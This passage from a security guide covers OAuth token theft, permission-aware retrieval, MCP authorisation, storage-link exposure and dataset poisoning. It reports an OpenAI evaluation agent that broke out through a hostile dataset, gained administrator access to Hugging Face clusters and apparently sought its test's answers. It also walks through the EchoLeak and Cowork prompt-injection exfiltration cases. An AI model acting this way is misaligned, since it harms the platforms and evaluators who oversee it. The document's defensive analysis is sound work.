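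According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over that employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. Vercel does not explain how the attacker went from having a token to controlling the Google account. Access to email can be enough to take over other accounts, because many services send login links and password resets by email, but this may not be how it happened.

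The attacker then read customers' environment variables, the settings a program loads when it starts, which often include API keys and database passwords. Customers could mark a variable as sensitive so that no one could read it back, but the attacker could decrypt variables without that mark. A gateway needs the same protection for its provider keys. Vercel's customers had to choose it for each secret, and Vercel has since introduced stronger defaults.

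Trend Micro traces the intrusion to password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February 2026. Context.ai gave no cause in its April statement. Vercel found a small number of additional affected accounts as it investigated, and closed the incident on 16 October. It also found some compromised accounts that seemed unrelated to the April attack, so a customer who discovered a theft that month could not assume Context.ai was the source.

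#### Approving connections

Google checked a valid token that a Vercel employee had approved. Vercel did not require an administrator to approve outside applications before staff could connect them. If it had, the administrator could have asked why an office tool needed every permission, and the employee might have received a connection with fewer permissions or no connection at all.

If approving a connection takes a fortnight, staff may send work documents to a personal account and connect that instead, where their employer can't see or revoke anything. A reasonable policy would let employees connect applications that ask only for their name and email address, and have an administrator review any that ask to read mail or files. The company should also list its existing connections and remove those that nobody uses.

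Closing the product did not cancel the copied tokens, because Google accepts a token even if the service that requested it no longer exists. If Context.ai had revoked every user's token in March, it might have stopped the attacker before Vercel lost anything. Neither company has said when the attacker first used the token, so it may already have been too late by then.

### Retrieval that respects permissions

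An assistant can also leak data without an intruder. To search a firm's documents quickly, a retrieval system indexes them in advance. It splits each document into passages and usually turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the system scores the passages by how well they match it and gives the best ones to the model.

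The program that builds the index needs to read everything. Using the same program and service account to answer questions is dangerous.

Suppose the law firm has two lawyers and three documents about settlements. Ana works on the Harbour case and Ben on the Mill case. Ben asks the assistant what the firm usually accepts in a settlement.

| Document | Who may read it | Match with Ben's question |
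|---|---|---|
| Harbour settlement memo | Ana | 0.92 |
| Mill settlement memo | Ben | 0.71 |
| Guide to settlements | Ana and Ben | 0.55 |

The assistant gives the model the two best matches. What Ben can learn depends on when, or whether, the system checks his permissions.

| Method | Documents the model receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search with the service account's rights | Harbour memo, Mill memo | Ben may learn the Harbour figure |
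| Rank first, then remove what Ben may not read | Mill memo | Nothing leaks from the text, but Ben misses the guide |
| Remove what Ben may not read, then rank | Mill memo, guide | Ben gets the two best documents he may read |

In the last method, the system returns the *k* highest-scoring documents in *A*(*u*), the set of documents that user *u* may read. The Harbour memo is never a candidate, so it can't influence the answer.

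Filtering by permission after ranking needs no change to the index, but it can make search useless in a large firm. Suppose Ben may read 2% of the documents and the system picks the ten best matches regardless of permissions. If matches were spread evenly across the firm's files, he would keep 0.2 of them on average, and all ten would be off limits in 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of searches. Ben mostly asks about his own cases, so the real share of searches with no results would be lower. Filtering after ranking can also leak information, because a search that returns one document where two were expected suggests that a hidden one matched.

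Telling the model not to mention the Harbour memo is no substitute for either filter. Once the memo is in the model's input, the model may reveal it in a careless summary or to a persistent user.

The system also has to get the user's identity from the login session. If the model writes "user: Ben" into its own search request, anyone who can influence the model can make it write "user: Ana".

#### Rules inside the database

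Some assistants query a database instead of searching documents. The model turns Ben's question into a query, and nobody can guarantee that the query will include the right restriction. With row-level rules, the database adds the restriction itself. A rule for an invoice table might let users see an invoice only if the firm has assigned them to the case it belongs to. A query for every invoice then returns only those from Ben's cases.

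Such a rule in METR's exposed query service could have kept the private test results from callers despite the bug, if METR had marked those rows correctly.

Row-level rules can fail because of how the assistant connects to the database. In the PostgreSQL database, table owners and administrators bypass these rules by default, so an assistant that connects as a table's owner sees every row in it. Programs also reuse database connections to save time. If the assistant sets the user to Ana for one query and doesn't change it before running Ben's query on the same connection, Ben receives Ana's rows. The assistant should use an account with no special rights, set the user for every transaction and refuse to run a query if no user is set.

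#### Stored answers

To save money, an assistant may store an answer and reuse it when someone asks the same question. For example, Ana asks about settlements at 9:00, every permission check works, and she gets an answer based on the Harbour memo. When Ben asks the same question at 9:05, a cache that matches on the question alone gives him the same answer without checking his permissions.

The safest solution is a separate cache for each user, but this loses most of the savings because few people ask the same thing twice. The firm could instead share answers among users with identical permissions, or store a list of the documents behind each answer and check that a new user is allowed to read all of them. Summaries and any notes the assistant keeps between conversations need the same precautions.

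#### Withdrawn permissions

An index usually holds a copy of each document's permissions, because checking the permissions of millions of files in the document store during every search would be too slow. The copy can go out of date. If the firm takes Ana off the Harbour case at noon and the index updates at 2 a.m., she can still find the memo through search for 14 hours.

A system can use the copied permissions to narrow the search, then check the few documents it finds against the live permissions before the model reads them. Ten results need only ten quick checks. If the document store doesn't respond, the assistant should leave those documents out, even if that makes it less useful during an outage. An out-of-date copy of the permissions does less harm when someone has gained access than when they have lost it, because a missing document is inconvenient but exposes nothing.

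Once Ana has read the passage, no check can undo that, but the firm can still delete the passage from the assistant's saved conversations. People often forget to do this when they remove access to the original.

### EchoLeak: hostile text through an authorised connection

Perfect permissions do not stop prompt injection. *Architecting secure Gen AI applications* recommends reading sensitive data under the user's own identity, but warns that instructions hidden in an incoming email or document can then run with that user's rights.

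Researchers at Aim Security demonstrated this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from public reports in *EchoLeak*. An outsider sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business correspondence but contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks a question, Copilot retrieves the email together with internal documents, follows the instructions and puts confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's app contacts that address while displaying the answer, which sends the details to the attacker without the employee clicking anything.

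Aim Security reported the flaw, now listed as CVE-2025-32711, in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before Aim published the details on 11 June, and there was no evidence that criminals had used it. Copilot was allowed to read the employee's files, and the email arrived like any other, but the checks for hostile text and outgoing data failed. A classifier missed the instructions, a filter missed the link, and the list of approved websites included a Microsoft service that could fetch pages from unapproved ones.

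Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, attributes such leaks to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. A developer can prevent the leak by reliably removing any one of the three, but useful assistants tend to need the first two.

#### Separating trusted from untrusted text

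A language model receives the user's question and the retrieved documents as one stream of text. Microsoft (2025) describes a technique called Spotlighting that helps the model tell them apart. The application can put random markers around the untrusted text, insert a special character between its words, or encode it in a form the model can decode. It also tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

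This makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. Microsoft calls such defences probabilistic, while deterministic ones guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of hostile emails and an attacker sends 200 different versions. If each independently had a 1% chance of getting through, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who can test versions against the same classifier may need far fewer attempts.

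A stricter separation keeps some text out of the model's input. Reddy and Gujral suggest that an assistant should answer questions about internal projects from internal sources, and use outside email only when the user asks for it. The lawyer could still request a summary of a client's message, but the model would not read that message alongside confidential files unless asked to. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak would then fail by design, although their table of defences marks this one as unable to stop the final leak. The written claim is more convincing than the table, because instructions that the model never reads can't affect it. But the rule depends on correct labels. If an employee saves an outsider's attachment in an internal folder, the assistant may treat untrusted text as an internal source.

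This rule hinders some jobs more than others. An engineer may rarely need outside email, but a lawyer or salesperson deals with outsiders all day.

#### Restricting outgoing links

The application that displays an answer can block images and links from any site it has not approved. It doesn't have to recognise hostile instructions, so rewording them doesn't help an attacker. Microsoft says it took deterministic steps of this kind against leaks through images and some untrusted links.

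Reddy and Gujral expect that strict limits on addresses would stop an EchoLeak-style leak, but that marking the untrusted text or monitoring outgoing data would not. They ran no experiments, so these are informed judgements.

An agent that can contact only approved sites can still leak data through one of them. Willison (2026) reports that researchers at Prompt Armor got files out of Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that could contact only a short list of domains, because Anthropic's own API was on the list. He also describes a Microsoft case from May 2026 in which an agent's messages could contain outside images, which leaked data when a user opened them. A developer therefore has to check whether each approved site forwards requests or stores data where a stranger can collect it. A site that does either needs a narrower rule, such as approval for a single address or account.

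#### Read-only access and approval

An assistant with read-only access cannot delete files, send phishing messages to colleagues or change a payment, even if a document contains instructions to do so. Read-only access is a good default for search and summaries. It would not have prevented EchoLeak, though, because displaying Copilot's answer was enough to send the data out, without an email. Read-only access prevents this kind of leak only if the assistant's display can't contact outside sites either.

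Administrators can also limit what the assistant reads. Microsoft lets a company label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them. A leak through Copilot can then expose only the other files.

For actions that the assistant does need, the application can ask the user first. In Outlook, Copilot drafts an email but the user has to send it. The approval page should show the actual recipient and content, supplied by the application, because a misled model may write a misleading summary. People also stop reading requests that appear every few minutes, so they are more likely to consider each one if the assistant asks before contacting a new recipient but not before opening each file.

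Microsoft is researching information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and limits where it may go. An application using it could block anything from being sent outside the company once both a confidential file and an outsider's email had influenced the result. That would give a firm guarantee but also stop some legitimate replies to clients.

### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

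Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 so that developers would not have to write a separate connection for each assistant and data source pair. An assistant acts as an MCP client and reaches each data source or tool through an MCP server.

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) did not require authentication for remote servers. Later versions added OAuth, and the current version dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still makes authorisation optional, but sets rules for servers that support it. Its OAuth rules cover servers reached over the web. A server that runs on the user's own computer is supposed to take its credentials from the computer's settings instead, which may mean an ordinary API key in a file.

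Suppose the lawyer's assistant connects to an MCP server for the firm's document store. Its first request has no token, so the server rejects it and indicates where to find the right authorisation server. The assistant then follows the consent steps described earlier, with three additions. It specifies that the token is for the document server. It sends a hash of a random secret at the start and the secret itself when it exchanges the one-time code, so anyone who intercepts the code can't use it. If the response names the authorisation server that sent it, the assistant checks that name against the one it recorded at the start. This prevents a malicious authorisation server from getting the assistant to send it a code issued by a legitimate one.

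The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees the protocol, lists that comparison among the July changes. Model Context Protocol (2026) also forbids clients from reusing their own credentials with a different authorisation server.

#### One token for one server

An MCP server must check each token's audience and reject any token that was not issued for it. If the lawyer's assistant sends a token to a weather server, the operator of that server therefore can't use the token on the document server.

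The document server may have to call another API, such as the file storage company's. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) bans the server from passing on the token it received, so it has to obtain a separate one from the storage company's authorisation server. If it forwarded the lawyer's token, the storage API would have to accept tokens meant for other services, and its logs could show the assistant as the caller when the request came from the document server. Separate tokens also let the firm cut off the document server without disconnecting the assistant from everything else.

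These rules would not have stopped the Drift thefts, because the thieves used each stolen token at the service it was meant for. The specification's advice on token lifetimes is more relevant. It recommends short-lived access tokens, and for programs that can't store a secret securely, such as desktop apps, it requires the authorisation server to replace the refresh token at each use. If a thief uses a stolen refresh token first, the genuine app will later present the same token after it has been replaced. The server can treat that as a sign of theft and revoke both the old token and its replacement.

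Even an MCP server that follows the authorisation rules perfectly can return a document containing hostile instructions, as Copilot's own mail search did in EchoLeak.

### How many servers comply

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched the internet and confirmed 7,973 live MCP servers.

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
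|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The specification makes authorisation optional, so a server with no authentication still complies with it. Such a server may also hold nothing private, and most of those the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations. One, however, was a company's customer database, meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

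Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in all. About 97% had a flaw in dynamic client registration, which lets a program sign itself up with an authorisation server without anyone approving it. This is convenient because a server's owner can't know every assistant that might connect, but an attacker can sign up a program too. The July specification keeps dynamic registration only for compatibility. The preferred replacement is for a program to identify itself by a web address where it publishes its details, which gives the authorisation server a domain to check.

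The 119 servers were not a random sample. If they had been, finding no clean servers would suggest that fewer than about 2.5% of all OAuth servers were free of these flaws. But the researchers could test only servers with automatic sign-up, and had to leave out 316 servers behind strict company access controls, which may well be better run. The study also appeared before the July revision, so it can't show how many servers follow the current rules.

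*Exposed by Design* (2026), which covers scans made in July, reports authentication deficiencies in 380 of the 414 servers audited, or 92%. That category is broader than having no authentication at all, which the study counts separately, and the two teams found their servers in different ways, so the figure doesn't mean that security had worsened sharply since the spring.

Many servers also disappear quickly. Of the 464 that the July researchers confirmed in one scan, 193 were missing from the next scan three days later. A company that checks once a year for MCP servers its staff have put online could miss most of the short-lived ones, including any that exposed a customer database.

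## A dataset as the way in: the Hugging Face intrusion

Like a hostile email read by an AI assistant, a hostile dataset can mislead the software that opens it, even when no language model is involved. In July 2026, an AI agent from an OpenAI evaluation of hacking skills uploaded a dataset to Hugging Face, whose computers opened it automatically. By the evening of 11 July, the agent had administrator access to several of Hugging Face's internal clusters (groups of machines that run programs together). It was apparently looking for the answers to its test.

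### What happens to an uploaded dataset

Suppose a university publishes 40,000 labelled contracts on Hugging Face. Without a preview, a visitor would have to download all of them to find out what the columns mean or whether the contracts are in English. Hugging Face's processing service therefore opens the files, identifies the columns, converts the rows to a common format and shows a table that visitors can browse and search.

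The programs that do this, called workers, continually open strangers' files that nobody has reviewed. Checking who uploaded a file helps little, because anyone can open an account and publish data.

The risk depends on what the worker has to do to read the file. In a plain table, it only has to find where each value begins and ends. Some formats also let the author include instructions to fetch part of the data from another file or calculate a value from a formula. The worker follows these instructions with its own permissions, which makes it another confused deputy. It can read files on its own machine that the uploader can't, and may then show their contents in the preview.

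### Datasets that came with programs

Hugging Face's Python library for loading datasets dates from 2020 and used to let dataset authors include a script, a short program that downloaded the files and arranged them in rows. Many early datasets had one. Scripts were convenient because researchers published data in many layouts, and a user could load any of them with one line of code. But that line also ran the author's program on the user's computer, where it could read the user's files and keys.

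Hugging Face phased out dataset scripts. In December 2023, it added a setting that let users say whether they trusted a dataset's code. From June 2024, the library ran a script only if the user had turned that setting on. Version 4.0, released in July 2025, removed support for scripts.

This protected users who upgraded, but it did not remove the risk to Hugging Face's servers. A user can avoid datasets from unknown authors, while a processing service opens every dataset it receives. Authors could also still include instructions without a script, by supplying a settings file that described where the data was and how to read it. The loader that interpreted those settings ran inside Hugging Face's production cluster.

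The intruder used two weaknesses in that loader. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, called one of them "a remote-code dataset loader", which sounds like the old scripts. The company's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) gave a fuller account on 27 July. Its summary, reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), doesn't mention a script. The first weakness involved HDF5, a scientific format in which one file can refer to another for its contents. The worker followed such a reference to files on its own machine and returned their contents. The second weakness, in a template that the worker filled in while reading a dataset's settings, let the intruder run code.

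In *Hugging Face Hacked*, Chizhik (2026) describes both as convenience features and argues that a service that processes outside data needs the same controls as one that runs outside code. To guard against a related attack, Hugging Face's loader fetched remote data only from approved addresses. The security company Elastic notes that this had blocked the intruder's earlier attempts to reach the cloud platform's credential service. The check did not cover files already on the worker's machine.

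### From one worker to several clusters

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the events, counts 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, including preparations on other companies' computers. Hugging Face says the activity inside its own systems lasted about two and a half days, in a passage quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Most of the actions failed. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That is an average of more than five a minute.

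The first weakness gave the intruder the worker's settings, which included passwords and access tokens. The second gave it control of the worker. The worker ran in a container, which normally keeps a program away from the rest of the machine. But Kubernetes, the system that managed Hugging Face's containers, can start a privileged container with access to all of a machine's files. The intruder started one, and, as *The Hugging Face Breach Was Not a Prompt Injection Problem* (Callahan, 2026) points out, no policy prevented it.

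Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) puts this at 19:53 UTC on Saturday, less than five hours after the intruder first gained a foothold. At 20:23 the intruder read a single stored secret that contained 136 production keys. By 22:43 it had administrator access to several clusters. From then on it relied mainly on credentials that Hugging Face's systems accepted as genuine.

| What the intruder obtained | What it gave access to | What would have limited the damage |
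|---|---|---|
| A fixed database password from the worker's settings | An internal database | A separate service that holds the password and answers only approved queries |
| A reusable key for the company's private network | 181 new devices on that network | A key that expires quickly or works only once |
| A key for signing identity tokens | New tokens with valid signatures | A key store that signs without releasing the key |
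| One credential shared by several clusters | Administrator access to those clusters | A different credential for each cluster, with fewer rights |
| Access to a GitHub integration | Permission to change internal code | Permission to read only, where that is enough |

According to noze, a configuration mistake gave the shared credential administrator rights. Short-lived tokens gave little protection once the intruder could sign new ones.

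The private network ran on software from Tailscale, which found no sign that the intruder had exploited a flaw in its product. Tailscale asks why anyone could read so many long-lived keys in one place. It recommends a proxy that adds the credential to each request. Such a proxy would also have protected METR's key. Tailscale has an interest in recommending this because it sells one, but the advice is sound whoever makes the proxy. An intruder inside a worker could still send requests through the proxy, but could not copy 136 keys and use them elsewhere.

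Hugging Face thinks a capable human could have found and used the same weaknesses. The agent's speed mattered mostly because it let the agent try many paths that failed, and those failures made the successful paths harder to spot.

### What the intruder reached and what it left alone

The only customer content the intruder opened was five datasets that appeared to contain challenges and solutions for security tests. It also read some records of searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (the apps that users host on its site).

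The intruder could read the internal database but did not change it, and noze reports that network records rule out a bulk copy. The intruder also had permission to change some of the company's code, but a review found no unauthorised changes. The published packages and container images matched their expected fingerprints.

Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that these findings are limited. Logs that show no bulk copy do not prove that nothing left the company, and the intruder certainly took credentials. The matching fingerprints are stronger evidence because they come from the packages themselves and do not depend on complete logs. They would be less reassuring if the intruder could also have changed the list of expected fingerprints.

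Some of Hugging Face's existing controls worked. Intelliway reports that the credential store refused 84 operations, a managed database rejected a connection from an unapproved address, and a rule on the build system blocked a malicious script. It also reports that no command to change the company's cloud resources succeeded. This is weaker evidence for the controls than it seems, because Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said that the agent made every destructive cloud request as a dry run, which simulates a change without making it. Forlini (2026) quotes this remark in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* and adds that OpenAI contributed to the account. Noze had seen no independent forensic report confirming the account.

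### What each repair prevents

Hugging Face fixed both of the loader's weaknesses, so the same dataset would no longer work as a way in. The fixes don't cover undiscovered flaws in other parts of the loader, and the remaining repairs matter more if someone finds one.

The company rebuilt the affected machines instead of only deleting the intruder's programs. An intruder with full control of a machine can hide a program or alter the tools that would detect it. Rebuilding from a copy removes both, as long as the copy dates from before the intrusion or comes from a source the intruder could not change.

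Hugging Face also replaced its credentials, including some that it did not know the intruder had taken. The intruder had encoded much of its traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually recovered. They decoded the rest with an open-weight model. If Hugging Face had replaced only the secrets from the first search, three-quarters of the recovered secrets would still have worked. After an intrusion like this, a company should replace every secret the compromised machine could read, including any signing keys.

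Stricter admission control addresses the intruder's move from the worker to the whole machine. When a program requests a new container, Kubernetes first checks the request against a set of rules. A rule against privileged containers would have blocked the one the intruder used. Some maintenance software needs such containers, so the rule must allow exceptions for named programs, but not for dataset workers.

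Hugging Face also separated parts of its systems that had trusted one another. Callahan reports that the service connecting its clusters now uses a different credential for each, so a stolen credential no longer gives access to the other clusters. The company blocked containers from reaching the cloud's metadata service, which provides a machine's temporary credentials, so a compromised worker can no longer use it to get the credentials of the machine it runs on.

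The last repair was to speed up alerts. Several security tools had noticed signs of the intrusion, but their alerts did not become urgent soon enough for anyone to see the whole attack as it unfolded. Hugging Face says a serious alert now reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week. At Saturday's average rate, the intruder would still have taken about 80 actions in 15 minutes, so alerts work best when other controls slow an intruder down.

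### Accepting outside data safely

A platform can start by accepting formats that contain only data, such as CSV and JSON, which give the software reading them nothing to run. Parquet, a more compact table format, is also suitable if the software rejects files that use its rarely used option to keep a column in another file. Hive Security similarly recommends the safetensors format for models because loading it cannot run code.

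The platform should limit settings just as strictly, accepting only a short list of fields and requiring a plain value of the right type in each. According to Callahan, the malicious template was in a field meant for a number, so a check for digits would have rejected it.

Even a simple format needs software to read it, and that software may have a bug. The platform should therefore assume that an intruder will eventually control a worker, and limit what the worker can reach. To process a dataset, a worker has to read one upload and write one result, and it needs no database password, network key or cluster identity.

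A separate coordinator could therefore start a new virtual machine for each dataset. It would give the worker two pre-signed URLs that expire after 15 minutes, one for reading the upload and one for writing the converted table. The coordinator would delete the machine when the job ends. An intruder who stole everything on the machine would get at most 15 minutes' access to a dataset they had uploaded themselves, and could spoil its preview. A virtual machine is a stronger barrier than an ordinary container because containers on the same machine share an operating system kernel.

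The worker also needs limits on where it can send data. The agent passed messages through ordinary file-sharing and request-logging sites, which a filter for suspicious addresses would probably have allowed. It also used public datasets on Hugging Face. Approving all of Hugging Face's API would leave that route open, much as Claude Cowork's access to Anthropic's API let researchers take files out. The firewall should allow only the locations the worker needs for its current job. Like a gateway, it has to run outside the machine it protects.

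These limits would not have prevented the first leak, because the worker returned the contents of its own files as dataset rows through the same API that delivers every preview. Callahan is right that network controls were irrelevant at that point, but they could have made the later stages much harder. Only removing the secrets from the worker would have made the first leak nearly useless to the attacker.

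Elastic also recommends an alert when a worker starts a command shell or a download tool. Converting a table rarely requires either, so the alert should produce few false alarms.

#### What the platform gives up

Processing each dataset in a separate virtual machine adds less overhead than it might seem to. Suppose a platform processes 100,000 datasets a day and each new machine takes five seconds to start. That adds about 139 hours of machine time a day, or about six machines running all day. Users would wait five seconds longer for a preview.

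The loss of flexibility is harder to avoid. A scientific archive may be too large to copy, so its owner might want a dataset that refers to files stored elsewhere. Under the strict design, the platform could not preview it. The owner could upload a small sample in a plain format. That would be enough for most visitors, but they could not search the whole collection. I expect platforms to face steady pressure to make exceptions, and they should process any dataset they exempt in an even more restricted environment.

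### What customers can do

Suppose the law firm wants to train a model on the university's contracts. The training program can usually download a public dataset without a token, but if the dataset is private, the firm should use a token that can only read that dataset. A thief with this token could copy the contracts but could not alter them before the firm's next training run. Staff who publish data need a separate token with write permission, and they should keep it off the training machine.

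After the intrusion, Hugging Face advised all users to replace their tokens as a precaution, although its later account did not list customers' tokens among the records the intruder read. Replacing tokens is much slower for a firm that has copied a single token into 30 programs than for one that gives each program its own.

The firm should also pin the dataset's version. Hugging Face gives each version a long identifier derived from its contents and history. By default, the library loads the latest version, so a training run on Tuesday may use different data from the same run on Monday. If the firm puts the identifier in its code, it gets the same files each time. It should use the full identifier, not a label such as "main", because the dataset's owner can move a label to a newer version.

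Pinning also helps if someone else takes over a dataset's name. Hive Security describes attackers who registered the names of deleted Hugging Face accounts and uploaded poisoned models under names that people already trusted. Someone could do the same with a dataset. A program that requested the dataset only by name would load the replacement, while one that requested the old identifier would get an error. The firm can keep its own copy of the pinned version so that the error doesn't stop its work.

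A pinned version may already contain poisoned data, and pinning also keeps out corrections. If the university removes 200 contracts because they contain personal details, the law firm will keep training on them until someone changes the identifier. Someone at the firm therefore has to check regularly for new versions, review the changes and decide whether to update.

Older datasets with scripts need more work. The firm could keep using a version of the library from before July 2025, but it would still be running the author's program on its own computers. It is safer to run the script once on an isolated machine with no credentials, save the result as a plain table and train from that.

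## Protecting training data at the source: a Microsoft storage link and poisoned web pages

Pinning a dataset to one version helps only if someone recorded what the files contained. Many publishers share only a link to their storage, and anyone who can write to that storage can change what the next user downloads. In June 2023, Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers had published a link that let anyone on the internet change the files.

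### The link that exposed 38 terabytes

Microsoft AI researchers put image-recognition code on GitHub, with instructions to download the trained models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* explains that the download link gave access to the whole storage account. Besides the models, the account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. These contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages from 359 employees. Microsoft (2023) found that no customer data was exposed and that its other internal services were not at risk.

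The link let people change files as well as read them. A stranger could have replaced the models with altered ones, and the models were in a format that can run code when loaded, as Hugging Face's old dataset scripts could. Neither company reported any tampering. Trend Micro has described another case of a Microsoft storage link that gave permission to write and delete.

The researchers first published the link in July 2020, set to expire on 5 October 2021. On 6 October, somebody changed the expiry date to 2051. Wiz doesn't say why, but people following the instructions had probably started to get errors. If Azure had limited new links to a week, the researchers would have needed another way to publish the models.

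Microsoft's scanner had also detected the link, but the company wrongly dismissed the finding as a false positive. Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft cancelled it two days later, almost three years after it appeared.

### What a signed link contains

Suppose the university that published 40,000 contracts stores them on Azure and wants the law firm to download them. Someone at the university can create a signed link, a web address with the permissions written into it. Microsoft calls this a shared access signature (SAS). The settings below come from Microsoft's *Create an account SAS*, which covers the type of link in the 2023 exposure.

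| Setting | What it controls | A careful choice for the contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Services and resource types | Which kinds of storage the link opens, and at what level | File storage, individual files only |
| Permissions | Reading, writing, deleting, listing and other actions | Reading only |
| Start and expiry | When the link works | One hour |
| Network addresses (optional) | Where requests may come from | The law firm's address |
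| Protocol | Whether the link also works without encryption, as it does by default | Encrypted connections only |
| Signature | Proof that someone with the account key approved the other settings | Added automatically |

The signature is a code calculated from the account's secret key and the other settings:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(account key, settings)

Azure checks the code by repeating the calculation, as AWS does for signed requests, so the law firm could not change "read" to "read and write". But the calculation doesn't involve the caller's identity, so the link works for anyone who finds it.

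These links are hard to track because the university's computer does the calculation and Azure keeps no record of the result. An administrator who inspects the account sees private storage but no list of the links that open it. Azure's logs can show only links that people have used, and the administrator has to turn on logging for each account and pay for it.

Cancelling a link is also awkward because the university has to replace the account key, which cancels every link signed with it. If it has given links to 40 partners under the same key, cancelling one means sending new links to the other 39. After the exposure, Microsoft recommended tying links to a stored access policy, a rule on the server that the owner can delete to cancel those links. But Azure doesn't support such policies for account-level links like the one that was exposed.

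Microsoft wrote that there was "no security issue or vulnerability" in the link feature. This is true in that Azure enforced exactly the permissions the researchers had chosen. Wiz's criticism is more useful to an administrator because a company can't review links it has no way to list.

### What Microsoft now recommends

For programs, Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* recommends managed identities instead of links. A managed identity lets a program authenticate through Entra ID without a stored key, and the owner can withdraw one program's access without affecting the others.

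If a link is necessary, Microsoft recommends a "user delegation" link. According to Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS*, the creator signs in through Entra ID to get a signing key, which is used in place of the account key. The link lasts at most seven days and can't grant more access than its creator has. The creator can also limit it to a chosen group of files.

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a preview of an option that limits the link to one named user. That user has to sign in as well as present the link (ellievail, 2026, *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity*). If the law firm accidentally published such a link, strangers could not use it.

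Administrators can also set a maximum lifetime for new links, but Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures* shows that the default setting, "Log", doesn't enforce it. Azure accepts a link that exceeds the maximum and records the violation if the administrator has set up logging. A link valid until 2051 could therefore work in an account with a seven-day maximum. Under "Block", Azure refuses such links. Microsoft suggests starting with "Log" to see which programs would stop working under "Block", and strongly recommends "Block" for enforcement.

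None of the short-lived links would have suited the researchers in 2023, because their public instructions had to let anyone download the models at any time. They needed a separate storage account that contained only the models and let everyone read them but only the publishing team change them. A mistake in the link's permissions could then have exposed nothing private, which is why Wiz recommends separate accounts for external sharing. A link that allowed writing, however, would still have let outsiders alter the models.

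### Web pages that change after approval

Some of the largest image datasets contain only lists of web addresses where users can find the images. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion image addresses with captions. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and copyright or privacy law may prevent the publisher from distributing copies. Each user therefore downloads the images from the original websites, which may have changed since the publisher collected the addresses.

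In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when those websites' domain names expire. Anyone can buy an expired name and decide what its old addresses return. They estimated that controlling at least 0.01% of any one of the datasets they priced would cost no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 images.

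| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Minimum share available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% |

Older datasets are usually more exposed, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release. Collecting it had taken nearly a year, and the domains of some of the first websites had already expired.

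To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought several expired domains and recorded the requests without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a simulation on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M. This made the trained model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts.

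The researchers found no evidence that anyone had done this. The only suspicious domain in CC-3M belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. For LAION-400M, they inspected a few thousand of the changed domains and found nothing malicious. This is reasonable evidence that such attacks were rare up to 2022, but it can't show whether they have become more common since the study described the method.

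#### File hashes and what they reject

A publisher can prevent this kind of attack by listing a hash of each image beside its address. The user's software hashes the image it downloads and discards it if the two hashes don't match. With a strong hash function such as SHA-256, an attacker can't feasibly make a different image with the same hash.

Checking hashes also rejects harmless changes, such as when a website shrinks an image or saves it in another format. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. A user who discarded the rest would lose 62% of the available images. An attacker with $1,000 could control about 2,600 images, so the check would reject nearly 700 harmless changes for each malicious one.

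A perceptual hash stays the same when an image changes only slightly, so using one would reject fewer harmless changes. But Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can design a poisoned image to match a given perceptual hash. The strict hash is better for a dataset too large for anyone to inspect. A lab can avoid most of the losses by downloading the images soon after publication and keeping its own copy, if the law allows it.

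Users also have to check the hashes. Six datasets now publish SHA-256 hashes of their images, and the researchers added an optional hash check to the most popular download program. FaceScrub and PubFig, two older face datasets, already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

#### Waiting before taking a snapshot

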